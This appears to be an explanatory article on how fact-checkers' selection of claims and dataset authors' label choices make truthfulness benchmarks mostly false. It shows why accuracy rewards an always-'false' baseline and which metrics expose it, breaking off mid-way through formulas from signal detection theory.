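# How editorial selection of claims shapes truthfulness benchmarks

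## How fact-checkers choose claims and how those claims become a benchmark

A truthfulness benchmark is a set of claims, which are statements that can be checked against evidence, and their known verdicts. Researchers use it to test whether an AI system can tell true claims from false ones. The system reads each claim, sometimes with evidence attached, and answers "true", "false" or something in between. The researchers then compare its answers with the verdicts and report a score.

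Reaching a verdict on a politician's statement takes work, because someone has to find the relevant statistic, figure out what it measures, call the politician's office and decide whether the statement is accurate. Researchers who need thousands of verdicts have therefore often turned to fact-checkers, journalists who publish assessments of whether public statements are accurate.

A benchmark that takes its verdicts from fact-checkers also inherits their choice of claims. Fact-checkers pick claims that look wrong, that matter, or that readers keep asking about. Dataset builders then pick again from what the fact-checkers published. Editorial selection covers both choices. The claim population is the whole set of claims that researchers want a score to cover, such as every factual statement that members of a parliament make in a year, or every post that someone might paste into a chatbot to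 ask whether it is true. Newsrooms don't try to draw a representative sample from either of these populations. What a score means depends on how the claims were chosen, which is easiest to see by following one claim.

Take an American senator who said that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll behind the claim, 40% of Americans called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. (The example comes from Brooks Jackson, a former director of the site FactCheck.org, by way of Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, an archived comparison of three American fact-checkers.)

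### From speech to verdict

Fact-checking starts with someone noticing a claim. At Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, one team member follows senior politicians' broadcast interviews each morning, and colleagues on a rota read newspapers, websites and social media. Software helps with broadcast transcripts and podcasts, mainly by catching claims that match ones the charity has already checked. Even so, Full Fact (2025) acknowledges that the team gets through only a tiny fraction of the material. The software also makes repeated errors easier to find than new ones. On well over 50 occasions, Full Fact has seen people confuse the number of patients on NHS waiting lists with the number of cases, and it can deal with each new instance quickly because the research already exists.

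After choosing a claim, fact-checkers research it. PolitiFact, an American site that started in 2007, first asks the speaker for a source, then consults official data, earlier reporting and experts willing to talk on the record. Its editors put the burden of proof on the speaker and judge a statement by the information available when the speaker made it. The writer proposes a rating, and a panel of at least three editors meets to decide it. Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of these meetings, reported that two votes out of three are enough, though editors strongly prefer unanimity and usually get it. Many meetings last 10 to 15 minutes, but a few have lasted hours.

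PolitiFact's scale, the Truth-O-Meter, has six steps:

- True: accurate, with nothing significant missing.
- Mostly True: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information.
- Half True: partly accurate, with important details missing or the context wrong.
- Mostly False: some truth in it, but it passes over critical facts that would change the impression.
- False: not accurate.
- Pants on Fire: not accurate, and ridiculous as well.

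PolitiFact rated the senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative Mostly True, and later changed the rating to Half True. Jackson disagreed with both ratings. Everyone in the dispute agreed on the poll, in which 40 per cent of Americans called themselves conservative. Because that isn't a majority, FactCheck.org, which has no rating scale, would have called the claim false and added that Americans are still more likely to call themselves conservative than moderate or liberal. The Washington Post's Fact Checker uses another system, giving one to four Pinocchios for degrees of falsehood and a "Geppetto" check mark for true claims.

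Graves found that FactCheck.org typically pursues only false claims, and that once a claim starts to look true the writer often drops it and picks another. Full Fact's practice is similar. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, a joint report by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) write that fact-checkers abandon some projects that are inconclusive or fail to uncover misinformation. They add that fact-checkers "do not check a randomised sample of all factual claims" in public debate. Published fact checks therefore lean towards false claims and clear-cut cases. Dropping claims after the research is a more drastic filter than choosing them beforehand, because it depends on the verdict. Even a newsroom that picked its claims at random would end up with an archive of false ones if it dropped those that turned out to be true.

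### What makes a claim worth checking

Fact-checkers are fairly open about how they choose claims, and they use similar criteria. A claim has to be checkable, which rules out opinion, and PolitiFact also allows some licence for hyperbole. The claim should be newsworthy. Full Fact will usually choose an error by the Prime Minister on national radio over one by a local councillor on local radio, and PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* says the site more often checks the party in power. The claim should also have consequences. Full Fact's health team, for example, looks at vaccine misinformation and unreliable treatments, which can injure people who act on them. Fact-checkers also favour claims that are already spreading or soon will be. Some claims come from the public. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Washington Post's fact-checking column, said its success depended largely on readers'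 suggestions, and Full Fact's criteria include posts that Facebook and Instagram users flag as possible misinformation.

PolitiFact journalists also consider whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong. Bill Adair, the site's creator, described the choice more loosely in a 2009 interview, saying "We choose to check things we are curious about." He added that if the staff thought an official or a talk show host was wrong, they would check. Selecting claims by prominence could in principle favour true and false claims alike, but selecting them by doubt favours false ones if journalists' hunches are any better than chance.

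Researchers have put some effort into pinning down harm. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), which draws on interviews with 23 professional fact-checkers around the world, reports that assessing harm is central to how they triage their work. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact checking what matters*, offers a procedure, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. It has three questions:

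1. If people believe the claim, will they come away with a substantively false understanding? A report of an air crash that gets the type of plane wrong usually fails here, since readers still learn correctly that a plane crashed, why, and how many people died.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question? One believer is enough for an armed attack on a restaurant, while a boycott that hurts a large company takes thousands.
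3. Do those believers have both the capacity and the motivation to act?

A newsroom that strictly selected claims by their potential for harm would publish few checks of small errors, and a benchmark that drew on its archive would contain few of them. In practice, newsrooms apply this criterion loosely. When Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied the model to 112 Full Fact articles about content that AI had or might have produced, they found that 66 dealt with claims that had little or no potential to cause a specific harm. In 19 cases the topic itself was inconsequential. Full Fact checked these claims anyway, presumably because they met some other criterion.

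*The truth game* (Cazzamatta, 2025) examines how fact-checkers combine these criteria, drawing on interviews with 40 fact-checkers and an analysis of 3,154 debunking articles published in 2022 by more than 20 organisations in eight countries. Three of the criteria work as thresholds: the claim must be of a kind that can be verified (checkability), the data and resources to verify it must exist (verifiability), and it must already have spread so far that a debunking won't simply advertise it (virality). Fact-checkers then consider ordinary news values such as prominence and timeliness, whose weight varies with the kind of newsroom. Independent organisations and the fact-checking desks of established media care more about who is speaking than the global news agencies do, and check public figures slightly more often. Independents give particular weight to requests from users, while the agencies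 and established media favour timeliness. These associations are moderate, but they mean that a dataset's mix of politicians' statements and online rumours depends partly on which publishers it draws from.

*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) describes whether a claim is worth checking as a many-sided and subjective judgment, so two journalists using the same criteria may well choose different claims. Cazzamatta's articles are all published debunkings, so they don't show which claims the same newsrooms considered but left alone.

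### What fact-checkers passed over in 2022

To find out which claims fact-checkers skip, researchers need a list compiled by someone else. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) uses a list from a group of academic organisations that monitored social media during the 2022 US midterm elections. Between 5 September and 1 December, the group catalogued 135 distinct false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the election on Twitter. Together, the rumours accounted for more than 1.8 million posts.

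For each rumour, two of the researchers independently searched Google with a short description and the words "fact check". They checked the first ten results for articles that addressed that rumour, and accepted articles only from outlets that the site Media Bias Fact Check rated as unbiased and highly credible. They kept 164 fact checks, covering 63 of the 135 rumours.

| Rumours | Fact-checked | Total | Share |
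|---|---|---|---|
| About statistically improbable results | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| About voter suppression | 6 | 32 | 19% |
| From before the election | 28 | 75 | 37% |
| From after the election | 35 | 60 | 58% |
| With above-average spread in the first 24 hours | 14 | 26 | 54% |
| With above-average involvement of large accounts | 23 | 38 | 61% |
| All | 63 | 135 | 47% |

The type of story made a striking difference. An allegation that a vote count is statistically impossible comes with numbers, and a fact-checker can sit down with the same numbers. A story about someone who couldn't vote often rests on that person's word. Wack and colleagues put the gap down to an understandable preference for what is easy to falsify, which fits Cazzamatta's verifiability threshold rather well. Nine rumours is a small group, but nine out of nine against six out of 32 is hard to blame on luck. (Rumours on the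 political right also got more checks than rumours on the left, a gap that shrank once the researchers allowed for the type of story.)

Fact-checkers describe virality as a precondition for checking a claim, but a rumour's spread in its first 24 hours hardly predicted whether they checked it. They checked 54% of the fast spreaders and 45% of the rest. One possible reason is that the people who compiled the list had already removed rumours with very low spread, so all those left may have spread widely enough to qualify. Checked rumours did spread more over their whole life, with a median of 9,613 posts, compared with 1,687 for unchecked ones.

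If a benchmark consisted of the 63 checked rumours, voter suppression would make up 10% of it, compared with 24% of the rumours in circulation. Improbable results would make up 14%, compared with 7% in circulation. A model could do well by being good with election statistics, and its score would be a poor measure of how it handles the more common, vaguer rumours.

The 47% figure may be a bit low, because fact checks that ranked far down in Google's results or came from outlets with a partisan rating weren't counted. A more serious limit is that the list leaves out accurate claims by design, so it can show which dubious stories fact-checkers prefer, but not how strongly they prefer dubious stories to true ones.

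### Who pays for the checking

Funding also affects which claims fact-checkers choose. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, launched a programme that pays outside organisations to fact-check posts on its platforms, and more than 100 have taken part. The programme excludes claims by politicians, a group that Meta defines to include candidates, office holders, many of their senior appointees, and parties and their leaders. *When politicians make claims, we are journalists*, a 2026 study of fact-checkers in the European Union, connects the programme with a broader shift in fact-checking from politicians' statements to viral rumours from anonymous accounts. In *The WEIRD governance of fact-checking and the politics of content moderation*, Vinhas and Bastos (2023) used interviews with 37 experts in 27 countries to describe the same shift outside the rich Western democracies.

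It is less clear how much of the shift Meta caused. The European fact-checkers insisted that they still check politicians on their own sites, with or without a label on Facebook. Over 70% of the survey respondents who worked within the programme said their organisation did so often or very often, though the survey reached only 23 people in the EU and relied on their impressions. One interviewee attributed the change in their organisation to the war in Ukraine. Whatever the cause, a benchmark built from fact checks from the early 2010s will probably contain mostly sentences from speeches and interviews, and one built from those of the early 2020s will contain many more viral posts.

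Fact-checkers are now losing some of this money. Meta ended the programme in the United States in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called fact-checkers too politically biased (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025) and announced a switch to notes written by users. Google stopped funding the Australian service AAP FactCheck. In September 2026, Meta began testing user-written notes in Latin America and suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end (Bell, 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). Meta's Oversight Board asked the company not to replace fact-checking with these notes (Geo News, 2026, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*).

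Volunteers who write Community Notes tend to check different claims from paid fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. A future benchmark that took its verdicts from notes would contain a different selection of claims, chosen for different reasons.

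How the loss of funding affects which claims newsrooms check is still mostly guesswork. An American fact-checker without Meta's money has less reason to rate viral Facebook posts and might go back to checking politicians. It might also publish less. *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a profession under financial strain. Nobody seems to have compared what American fact-checkers covered before and after January 2025.

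### From archive to test set

Once the verdict on the senator is online, the fact-checker can add ClaimReview to the page. ClaimReview is a short piece of open-source code that records, in machine-readable form, the claim assessed, who made it, its rating and who gave the rating. A small group that included Kessler developed the idea in 2015, and fact-checkers have since tagged more than 250,000 articles, according to Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact. The code was meant to help search engines recognise and highlight fact checks. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* cites 120 million views of fact checks in the EU over six months of 2024.

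In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase ClaimReview out of its search results, saying that few sites used it and that it no longer added much for users. The code still works everywhere else, but newsrooms now have less reason to add it. If they stop, researchers lose a convenient source.

ClaimReview puts claims and verdicts from many publishers into the same fields. Without it, researchers have to write a separate program for each site or search by hand. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues collected their 112 articles by hand. Full Fact's site had no tag for AI-related checks, so they searched it for words such as "AI" and "artificial", watched for new articles until the end of March 2026, added some from the charity's internal records and removed irrelevant results. The dates of such a collection matter, because claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of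 Full Fact's checks in the period they studied but would have made up 8% a year earlier.

ClaimReview standardises the fields but not the verdicts. One publisher's rating reads "Half True", another's "Three Pinocchios", and dataset authors have to translate both into their own labels. Merging False with Pants on Fire loses little, since both mean that the statement is inaccurate. Ratings in the middle of the scale are harder to translate. If the only labels are "true" and "false", the senator's claim is labelled true under PolitiFact's first rating and false under Jackson's reading. PolitiFact's second rating, Half True, could become either label. Dataset authors could also leave the claim out, but removing an ambiguous case makes the benchmark easier.

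LIAR, an early benchmark that William Yang Wang released in 2017, contained about 12,800 short statements from PolitiFact and kept all six ratings as separate labels instead of merging them. One label was "barely true", PolitiFact's name for Mostly False when Smart Politics (2011) described the scale. Wang's best model used the statement and details about the speaker, and it chose the right label 27% of the time, compared with 21% for giving every statement the most common label. LIAR is now outdated as a test of what models can do, but its method is easy to repeat. Researchers take claims and their ratings from a fact-checker's archive and have a model predict each claim's rating.

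### What the counts mean

Once the claims are labelled, scoring a model takes only arithmetic. The base rate is the share of claims in a set with a given label, usually "false". In this invented example, a benchmark has 200 claims and a model answers them as follows.

| | Model answers "false" | Model answers "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| True claims | 10 | 40 | 50 |
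| All claims | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The base rate of false claims is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Recall is the share of false claims that the model calls false, here 120 out of 150, or 80%. Specificity is the share of true claims that it calls true, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of the claims it calls false that really are false, here 120 out of 130, or 92%.

If the same model checks 200 claims from a population in which only 10% are false, and its recall and specificity stay at 80%, it catches 16 of the 20 false claims. It also wrongly calls 36 of the 180 true claims false. Its precision is then 16 out of 52, or 31%, so more than two out of three of its "false" answers are mistakes.

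The assumption is also generous, because a model that catches 80% of the false claims that journalists found suspicious and were able to check and settle may do much worse on rumours about voter suppression that rest on one person's word. Its specificity was measured on only 50 true claims, each of which, unlike most true claims, looked interesting enough for someone to check and publish.

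## Why most claims in these benchmarks are false

Even when a benchmark draws on people who usually say true things, most of its claims can be false if fact-checkers are much more likely to select a false claim than a true one.

### The selection model

Suppose politicians in a country make 10,000 checkable claims in a year, and 500 of them (5%) are false. Fact-checkers can't check them all. They publish checks of 6% of the false claims (30) and 0.2% of the true ones (19). Their archive for the year holds 49 claims, and 61% of them are false.

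The selection ratio is how many times likelier a false claim is to be selected than a true one. In this invented example it is 6% divided by 0.2%, or 30. The rest is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of false claims for each true one. The odds in the population are 500 to 9,500, or about 0.053. The odds in the archive are 30 to 19, or about 1.58, which is 30 times as high. The same relation holds for any numbers:

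odds of "false" among selected claims = odds of "false" in the population × selection ratio

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a share, so 1.58 divided by 2.58 gives 61%. This share doesn't depend on the number of claims checked. A newsroom with ten times the staff, checking 60% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones, would have 490 claims in its archive, and 61% of them would still be false.

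When claims pass through several rounds of selection, the effects of the rounds multiply. Suppose a false claim is 10 times as likely as a true one to catch a journalist's attention, and the newsroom then publishes every false claim it researches but only a third of the true ones. A false claim is then 10 × 3 = 30 times as likely as a true one to be published. Dataset authors add another round of selection, which can favor true claims instead.

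The trouble starts when someone tries to run the formula backwards. An archive that is 61% false fits every row of this table:

| False claims in the population | Selection ratio needed for 61% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 156 |
| 5% | 30 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 20% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 2.4 |
| 61% | 1 |

The share of false claims in a benchmark is not, on its own, evidence of how often people speak falsely. Most claims in a fact-checking archive could be false because politicians very often say false things or because fact-checkers rarely check true claims. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need information from outside the archive, such as verdicts on a random sample of claims.

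A single ratio for the whole population is also a simplification, because fact-checkers may favour false claims strongly among viral posts but only mildly among budget speeches. The formula then applies to each group separately, and the overall figure depends on each group's share of the claims.

### How AVeriTeC came to be 62% false

AVeriTeC is a benchmark of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with each claim paired with evidence from the web. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) describes an attempt to counteract the journalists' preference for false claims, so the benchmark is a good test of how far a dataset author can correct for that preference.

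They started with 8,000 English-language articles found through a Google search service that runs on ClaimReview tags. From the 2020 and 2021 fact checks, they took every claim that fact-checkers had marked true and a random selection of the others. In the model's terms, their own round of selection had a ratio below 1.

They then threw out 537 duplicates and 802 articles that were dead or behind a paywall. The rest went through several annotators, none of whom saw the same claim twice:

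1. The first annotator extracted the claim and added any missing context, so that "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" became a statement about Nigeria. This annotator also translated the fact-checker's verdict into one of four labels.
2. The second wrote questions about the claim, answered them with evidence from the web, and gave a verdict.
3. The third saw the claim, the questions and the answers, but not the fact-checking article, and gave another verdict.

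If the second and third annotators disagreed, two new annotators repeated their steps. If those two also disagreed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim. They also dropped predictions, opinions and claims that depended on images, audio or video. They divided the remaining claims by date, using the oldest for training and the newest for testing.

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
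| Claims | 3,068 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Refuted | 56.8% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| Supported | 27.6% | 24.4% | 25.5% |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 6.4% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Not enough evidence | 9.2% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

Even after this rebalancing, the test split has more than two refuted claims for every supported one. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute this to their reliance on fact-checking articles. The pool they drew from must have been even more lopsided. For instance, if they kept one in three of the claims not marked true, the pool had about seven refuted claims for every supported one.

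Two years of fact checks yielded roughly 1,220 supported claims across the dataset's three splits. There were no more to add, so the only way to even out the two main labels would have been to discard about 1,400 refuted claims, nearly a third of the dataset.

The 62% also depends on labelling rules, some of which lower it. A claim that is true but misleading gets the cherry-picking label, as with "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. Many fact-checkers call a claim false if nobody can find support for it, but AVeriTeC's guidelines generally put such claims under "not enough evidence". Other rules raise the figure. If one part of a claim is wrong and another is unresolved, the claim counts as refuted. "Poland has had no terror attacks" also counts as refuted, because the evidence showed none before 2015 but some afterwards.

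A second set of annotators relabeled 100 of the claims. Their agreement with the first set was 0.619, on a scale where 0 means picking among the four labels at random and 1 means perfect agreement. This corresponds to the same verdict on about 71 of the 100 claims. The disagreements may partly cancel out in the totals, but the labels are too uncertain for the decimal in 62.0% to mean much.

### What other dataset authors did

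Gupta and Srikumar (2021) addressed the imbalance more bluntly in X-Fact, a dataset of 31,189 claims in 25 languages other than English. They began with data from 85 fact-checkers and removed more than half of them, 54 websites on which a single label covered more than 80% of the claims, because it is difficult to train a model on such lopsided data. That label was presumably "false" in most cases. If so, they removed the fact-checkers with the strongest preference for false claims.

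"False" remained the most common of X-Fact's seven labels, and its approximate share can be calculated from a published score. A baseline that answers "false" to every claim gets a macro F1 of 6.9% on the main test set. (F1 is the harmonic mean of a label's precision and recall, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the labels.) The baseline's recall on "false" is 100% and its precision equals the share of false claims, *p*, so its F1 for that label is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). It scores zero on the other six labels. If all seven labels occur in the test set, its F1 for "false" is therefore 7 × 6.9% = 48.3%, which makes *p* about 32%. This share is low partly because the dataset excludes the lopsided sites and partly because "mostly false" is a separate label.

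The CLARITI project built a system for detecting misinformation on social media. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project's dataset had roughly 13,000 claims from 115 organisations, and that about 95% of the claims counted as misinformation. The project classed "Half True" as misinformation, left out inconclusive verdicts and kept only claims on which the fact-checkers were unanimous.

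The CLARITI team considered adding articles from trusted news outlets as examples of true content, but decided against it because a model might learn to tell the added articles from the original claims. That would make the task look easier without teaching the model anything about truth. The worry is sensible because true claims from a different source, though they improve the base rate, also differ from the false ones in style, length and subject.

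Two more recent datasets are larger, and their base rates are harder to interpret. For one of them, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) combined X-Fact with newer claims from ClaimReview to get 61,514 claims in 30 languages. The paper breaks them down by language and topic but not by verdict. X-Fact had already excluded sites with lopsided verdicts. Saju and colleagues filtered the newer claims by the publisher's credentials and by whether the text alone was enough to check the claim. Those filters don't correct for lopsided verdicts, so the newer part may well contain a larger share of false claims.

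That possibility complicates one of Saju and colleagues' results. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, was 66% accurate on claims from before its training data ended and 80% accurate on later claims, although it should know less about later events. They suggest that OpenAI may have kept updating the model, or that the model judges claims by their wording. A rise in the share of false claims would also increase the accuracy of any model that leans towards answering "false".

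The other dataset, *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), contains 118,112 claims that 39 organisations checked in English between 1995 and 2025. Unlike X-Fact, it includes newsrooms that have no rating scale and explain their verdicts in sentences, which had to be turned into labels. Altuncu and colleagues mapped 68 short verdicts by hand, which labelled 72,309 fact checks, and trained a language model on these to label the remaining 45,803. The model was right 85% of the time in testing, and they reviewed its 1,564 least confident answers themselves. Almost two in five labels in FACTors come from the model. At the error rate from testing, nearly 7,000 of them would be wrong, and if the mistakes favour the most common label, FACTors will look more imbalanced than it is.

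### Where to cut the scale

Many of the differences between these datasets come from how researchers reduce PolitiFact's scale to two labels, rather than from which claims journalists pick. Half True is the awkward rating because it doesn't clearly belong under either label.

Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, count it as false. They collected 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, had rated between 2008 and 2023, in order to study which party's politicians the statements mention. By their count 25,398 are false, or 72.5%, and the two sites have almost exactly the same share. As a robustness check, they repeated the analysis without the statements of mixed veracity, such as those rated Half True by PolitiFact or Mixture by Snopes. This left 29,596 statements, so 5,418 must have had a mixed rating. Those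 figures are enough to work out the base rate under each rule:

- With mixed ratings as false, 25,398 of 35,014 statements are false, or 72.5%.
- With mixed ratings left out, 19,980 of 29,596 are false, or 67.5%.
- With mixed ratings as true, 19,980 of 35,014 are false, or 57.1%.

The journalists' choices and verdicts are identical in all three cases, yet the base rate changes by 15 percentage points and the odds of "false" halve, from 2.6 to 1.3. Anyone who used the formula to estimate the selection ratio would also get half the value, unless they recounted the population by the new rule, because a figure such as "5% of claims are false" also depends on how half-truths are counted.

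*A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) counts Half True as true in a collection of 22,337 PolitiFact statements. The senator's claim about conservative Americans, whose final rating was Half True, is therefore true under this rule but false under the one Chuai and colleagues use.

For some topics, this changes whether most claims are labeled false. Li and colleagues find that 39% of statements about the economy are false, while Chuai and colleagues, whose figures include Snopes, find 62%. For health care, the figures are 53% and 73%. A researcher could therefore cite a published dataset to describe fact-checked claims about the economy as either mostly true or mostly false.

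Li and colleagues' overall total is more puzzling. They report 15,321 false statements, or 68.6%, and 7,016 true ones. But Chuai and colleagues found 6,199 PolitiFact statements rated True or Mostly True, so only about 800 of the 7,016 could be rated Half True. That is less than 4% of the collection, whereas mixed ratings make up 15% of the statements from the two sites together. The topic figures look about right for the stated rule but the total doesn't, so the 57.1% above is a better guide to what happens when half-truths count as true.

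The next table compares the usable figures. The last column shows the selection model's results for the invented population from the start of this section, in which 5% of claims are false.

| Dataset | What counts as false | Share false | Selection ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Fact, main test set (Gupta and Srikumar) | "False" only, out of seven labels | about 32% | 9 |
| PolitiFact and Snopes (Chuai and colleagues) | Mixed ratings count as true | 57.1% | 25 |
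| AVeriTeC, test split (Schlichtkrull and colleagues) | "Refuted" only, out of four labels | 62.0% | 31 |
| PolitiFact and Snopes (Chuai and colleagues) | Mixed ratings count as false | 72.5% | 50 |
| CLARITI (Domínguez Hernández and colleagues) | "Half True" counts as misinformation | about 95% | 361 |

These ratios are only illustrations, since nobody knows whether the true rate is 5%, and it can't be 5% under every one of these definitions. Still, journalists' preferences alone probably don't explain a ratio of 361. More likely, many of CLARITI's claims came from a pool that was already full of falsehoods, such as posts that users had flagged.

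### From politicians to viral posts

If viral posts are false more often than politicians' statements, the shift towards checking them should have raised the share of false claims over the years. The available figures support this. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the most common topic tag is "Facebook fact-checks", with 4,335 statements, of which 92% are false, compared with 67% of statements tagged "politics" and 62% of those about state budgets. Only three of the 1,415 statements tagged "junk news" are true.

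Li and colleagues provide a rough comparison over time. PolitiFact rated 72% of the statements it checked after June 2021 either False (54%) or Pants on Fire (18%). From 2008 to 2023, clearly false ratings made up only 57% of the total at PolitiFact and Snopes combined, even with Mostly False included. Li and colleagues link the change to PolitiFact's growing coverage of suspicious social media posts, most of which it rates False.

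Over the full 15 years, statements with the Facebook tag raise the share of false statements in Chuai and colleagues' data only slightly, from 69.7% to 72.5%. Facebook posts could have a much bigger effect on a benchmark of recent claims. If half its claims were Facebook posts and the other half resembled the rest of the archive, about 81% would be false.

AVeriTeC covers a much shorter time, but its refuted share also rises, from 56.8% in the training split to 62.0% in the test split. The training split ends in August 2020, and the test split runs from November 2020 to December 2021. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in splits of this size. Over the same period, claims about numbers fell from 34% to 22% of the total, and claims about events or non-numerical facts rose from 58% to 70%. That is roughly what one would expect if the later claims included more rumours and fewer statistics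 from speeches. Schlichtkrull and colleagues traced 20 random claims and found that 11 were social media posts and only four came from politicians' speeches.

Elections may also raise the share of false claims. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of false statements in the archives tends to grow as an American election approaches, while the number of true ones stays fairly steady. The difference in timing is small, though. False statements appeared an average of 11.3 months before the next election, and true ones 12.3 months. AVeriTeC's development split covers the two months before the 2020 presidential election, but its share of refuted claims is no higher than that of the test split, which covers the following year.

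## The strategy of always answering "false" and the metrics that expose it

The always-false strategy, which answers "false" to every claim, gets a respectable score on a benchmark where most claims are false. A model can learn a milder form of this strategy without its developers intending it, and several published systems are less accurate than always answering "false" would be.

### One answer, 1,000 claims

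AVeriTeC's test split makes the arithmetic easy, because it has exactly 1,000 claims. Annotators labelled 620 of them refuted, 255 supported, 63 as resting on conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and 62 as lacking enough evidence. The always-false strategy answers "refuted" 1,000 times, and six common metrics score it like this:

- Accuracy is the share of all claims that a system answers correctly. Here that is 620 out of 1,000, or 0.62.
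- F1 on a label is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). On "refuted", the strategy has a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.24 ÷ 1.62 = 0.765.
- Macro F1 averages this over the four labels. The strategy never gives the other three answers and scores 0 on each, so its macro F1 is 0.765 ÷ 4 = 0.19.
- Balanced accuracy is the average over labels of the share of claims with that label that a system answers correctly. Here that is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25.
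- Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement). Observed agreement is the accuracy. Expected agreement is the average accuracy that the same answers would get if someone shuffled them among the claims. Shuffling 1,000 identical answers changes nothing, so both are 0.62 and kappa is 0.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between answers and labels. With two labels, "refuted" and everything else, it is (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]. TP is the 620 refuted claims that the strategy calls refuted, and FP is the 380 others that it also calls refuted. FN and TN, the refuted and other claims that it calls something else, are both 0. The formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which by convention counts as 0.

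Of the six numbers, only the first two make the strategy look passable. Macro F1 and balanced accuracy are slightly hard to interpret because a worthless strategy scores 0.19 on the first and 0.25 on the second. With two labels instead of four, its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. It scores 0 on kappa and the Matthews coefficient regardless of the number of labels.

Not all versions of kappa expose the always-false strategy. The version that Schlichtkrull and colleagues used for AVeriTeC's annotators sets expected agreement at 0.25, which gives the strategy a score of (0.62 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.49.

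Schlichtkrull and colleagues also published F1 by label for the first systems they tried on AVeriTeC: three versions of their own pipeline, and ChatGPT.

| System | F1 on "refuted" | F1 on "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" | 0.77 | 0 |
| Pipeline without evidence | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Full pipeline with web search | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Pipeline with the annotators' evidence | 0.74 | 0.48 |

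On refuted claims, always answering "false" beats every system, including the one that received the annotators' evidence. This holds on either evaluation split, since the constant answer still gets an F1 of 0.76 on the development split, where 61% of claims are refuted. It also beats the pipeline without evidence on macro F1, 0.19 to 0.17. Only the right-hand column shows that the systems can do something the constant answer can't.

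Those systems date from 2023, but newer ones have the same trouble. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested a range of models on AVeriTeC and three other datasets. Refuted claims make up nearly 60% of their AVeriTeC training labels, so always answering "refuted" should be right about 60% of the time. AIC CTU, the system that won the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, was right 60.6% of the time. Longformer, a smaller model trained on the dataset, scored 57.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved evidence scored 52.6%. SANCTUARY, the competition's runner-up, did clearly better at 70.9%.

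An accuracy of 57.5% looks solid next to the lowest baseline in that comparison, random guessing, which gets 28%. A row for the constant answer would have been easy to add and would have made the result look less impressive. AIC CTU still improves on the constant answer, with a macro F1 of 0.37, about twice as high, but this is only visible because Usmanova and colleagues report more than accuracy. Their results also support their recommendation to publish F1 for each label. Llama 3.1 70B with retrieved evidence has an accuracy of 71% but a macro F1 of only 0.43, partly because its F1 on conflicting evidence is zero.

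Saju and colleagues use a baseline of 50%, which they call chance level because the models had to choose between "true" and "false". Always answering "false" would instead score the percentage of claims in the dataset that are false, which they don't report. If that were 70%, only GPT-4o, at 73%, would beat this strategy. GPT-3.5 (69%), Llama 3.1 8B (64%) and two other models would do worse. GPT-4o also declined to judge 43% of the claims, so its 73% must refer to the rest, which means it answered about 42% of all the claims correctly.

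### Skill and leaning

People who study perception ran into this problem long ago. A listener who says "I heard it" on every trial never misses a faint tone, so a good score on the trials with a tone doesn't measure their hearing. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity (d′), which is how well someone can tell the two kinds of trial apart, from the criterion, or response bias (c), which is the answer they lean towards.

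Applied to claims, the theory works as if the model gave each claim a suspicion score. False claims get higher scores on average than true ones, but the two groups overlap. The model answers "false" whenever the score exceeds some threshold. Then d′ is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from recall and specificity:

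d′ = z(recall) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(1 − specificity)]

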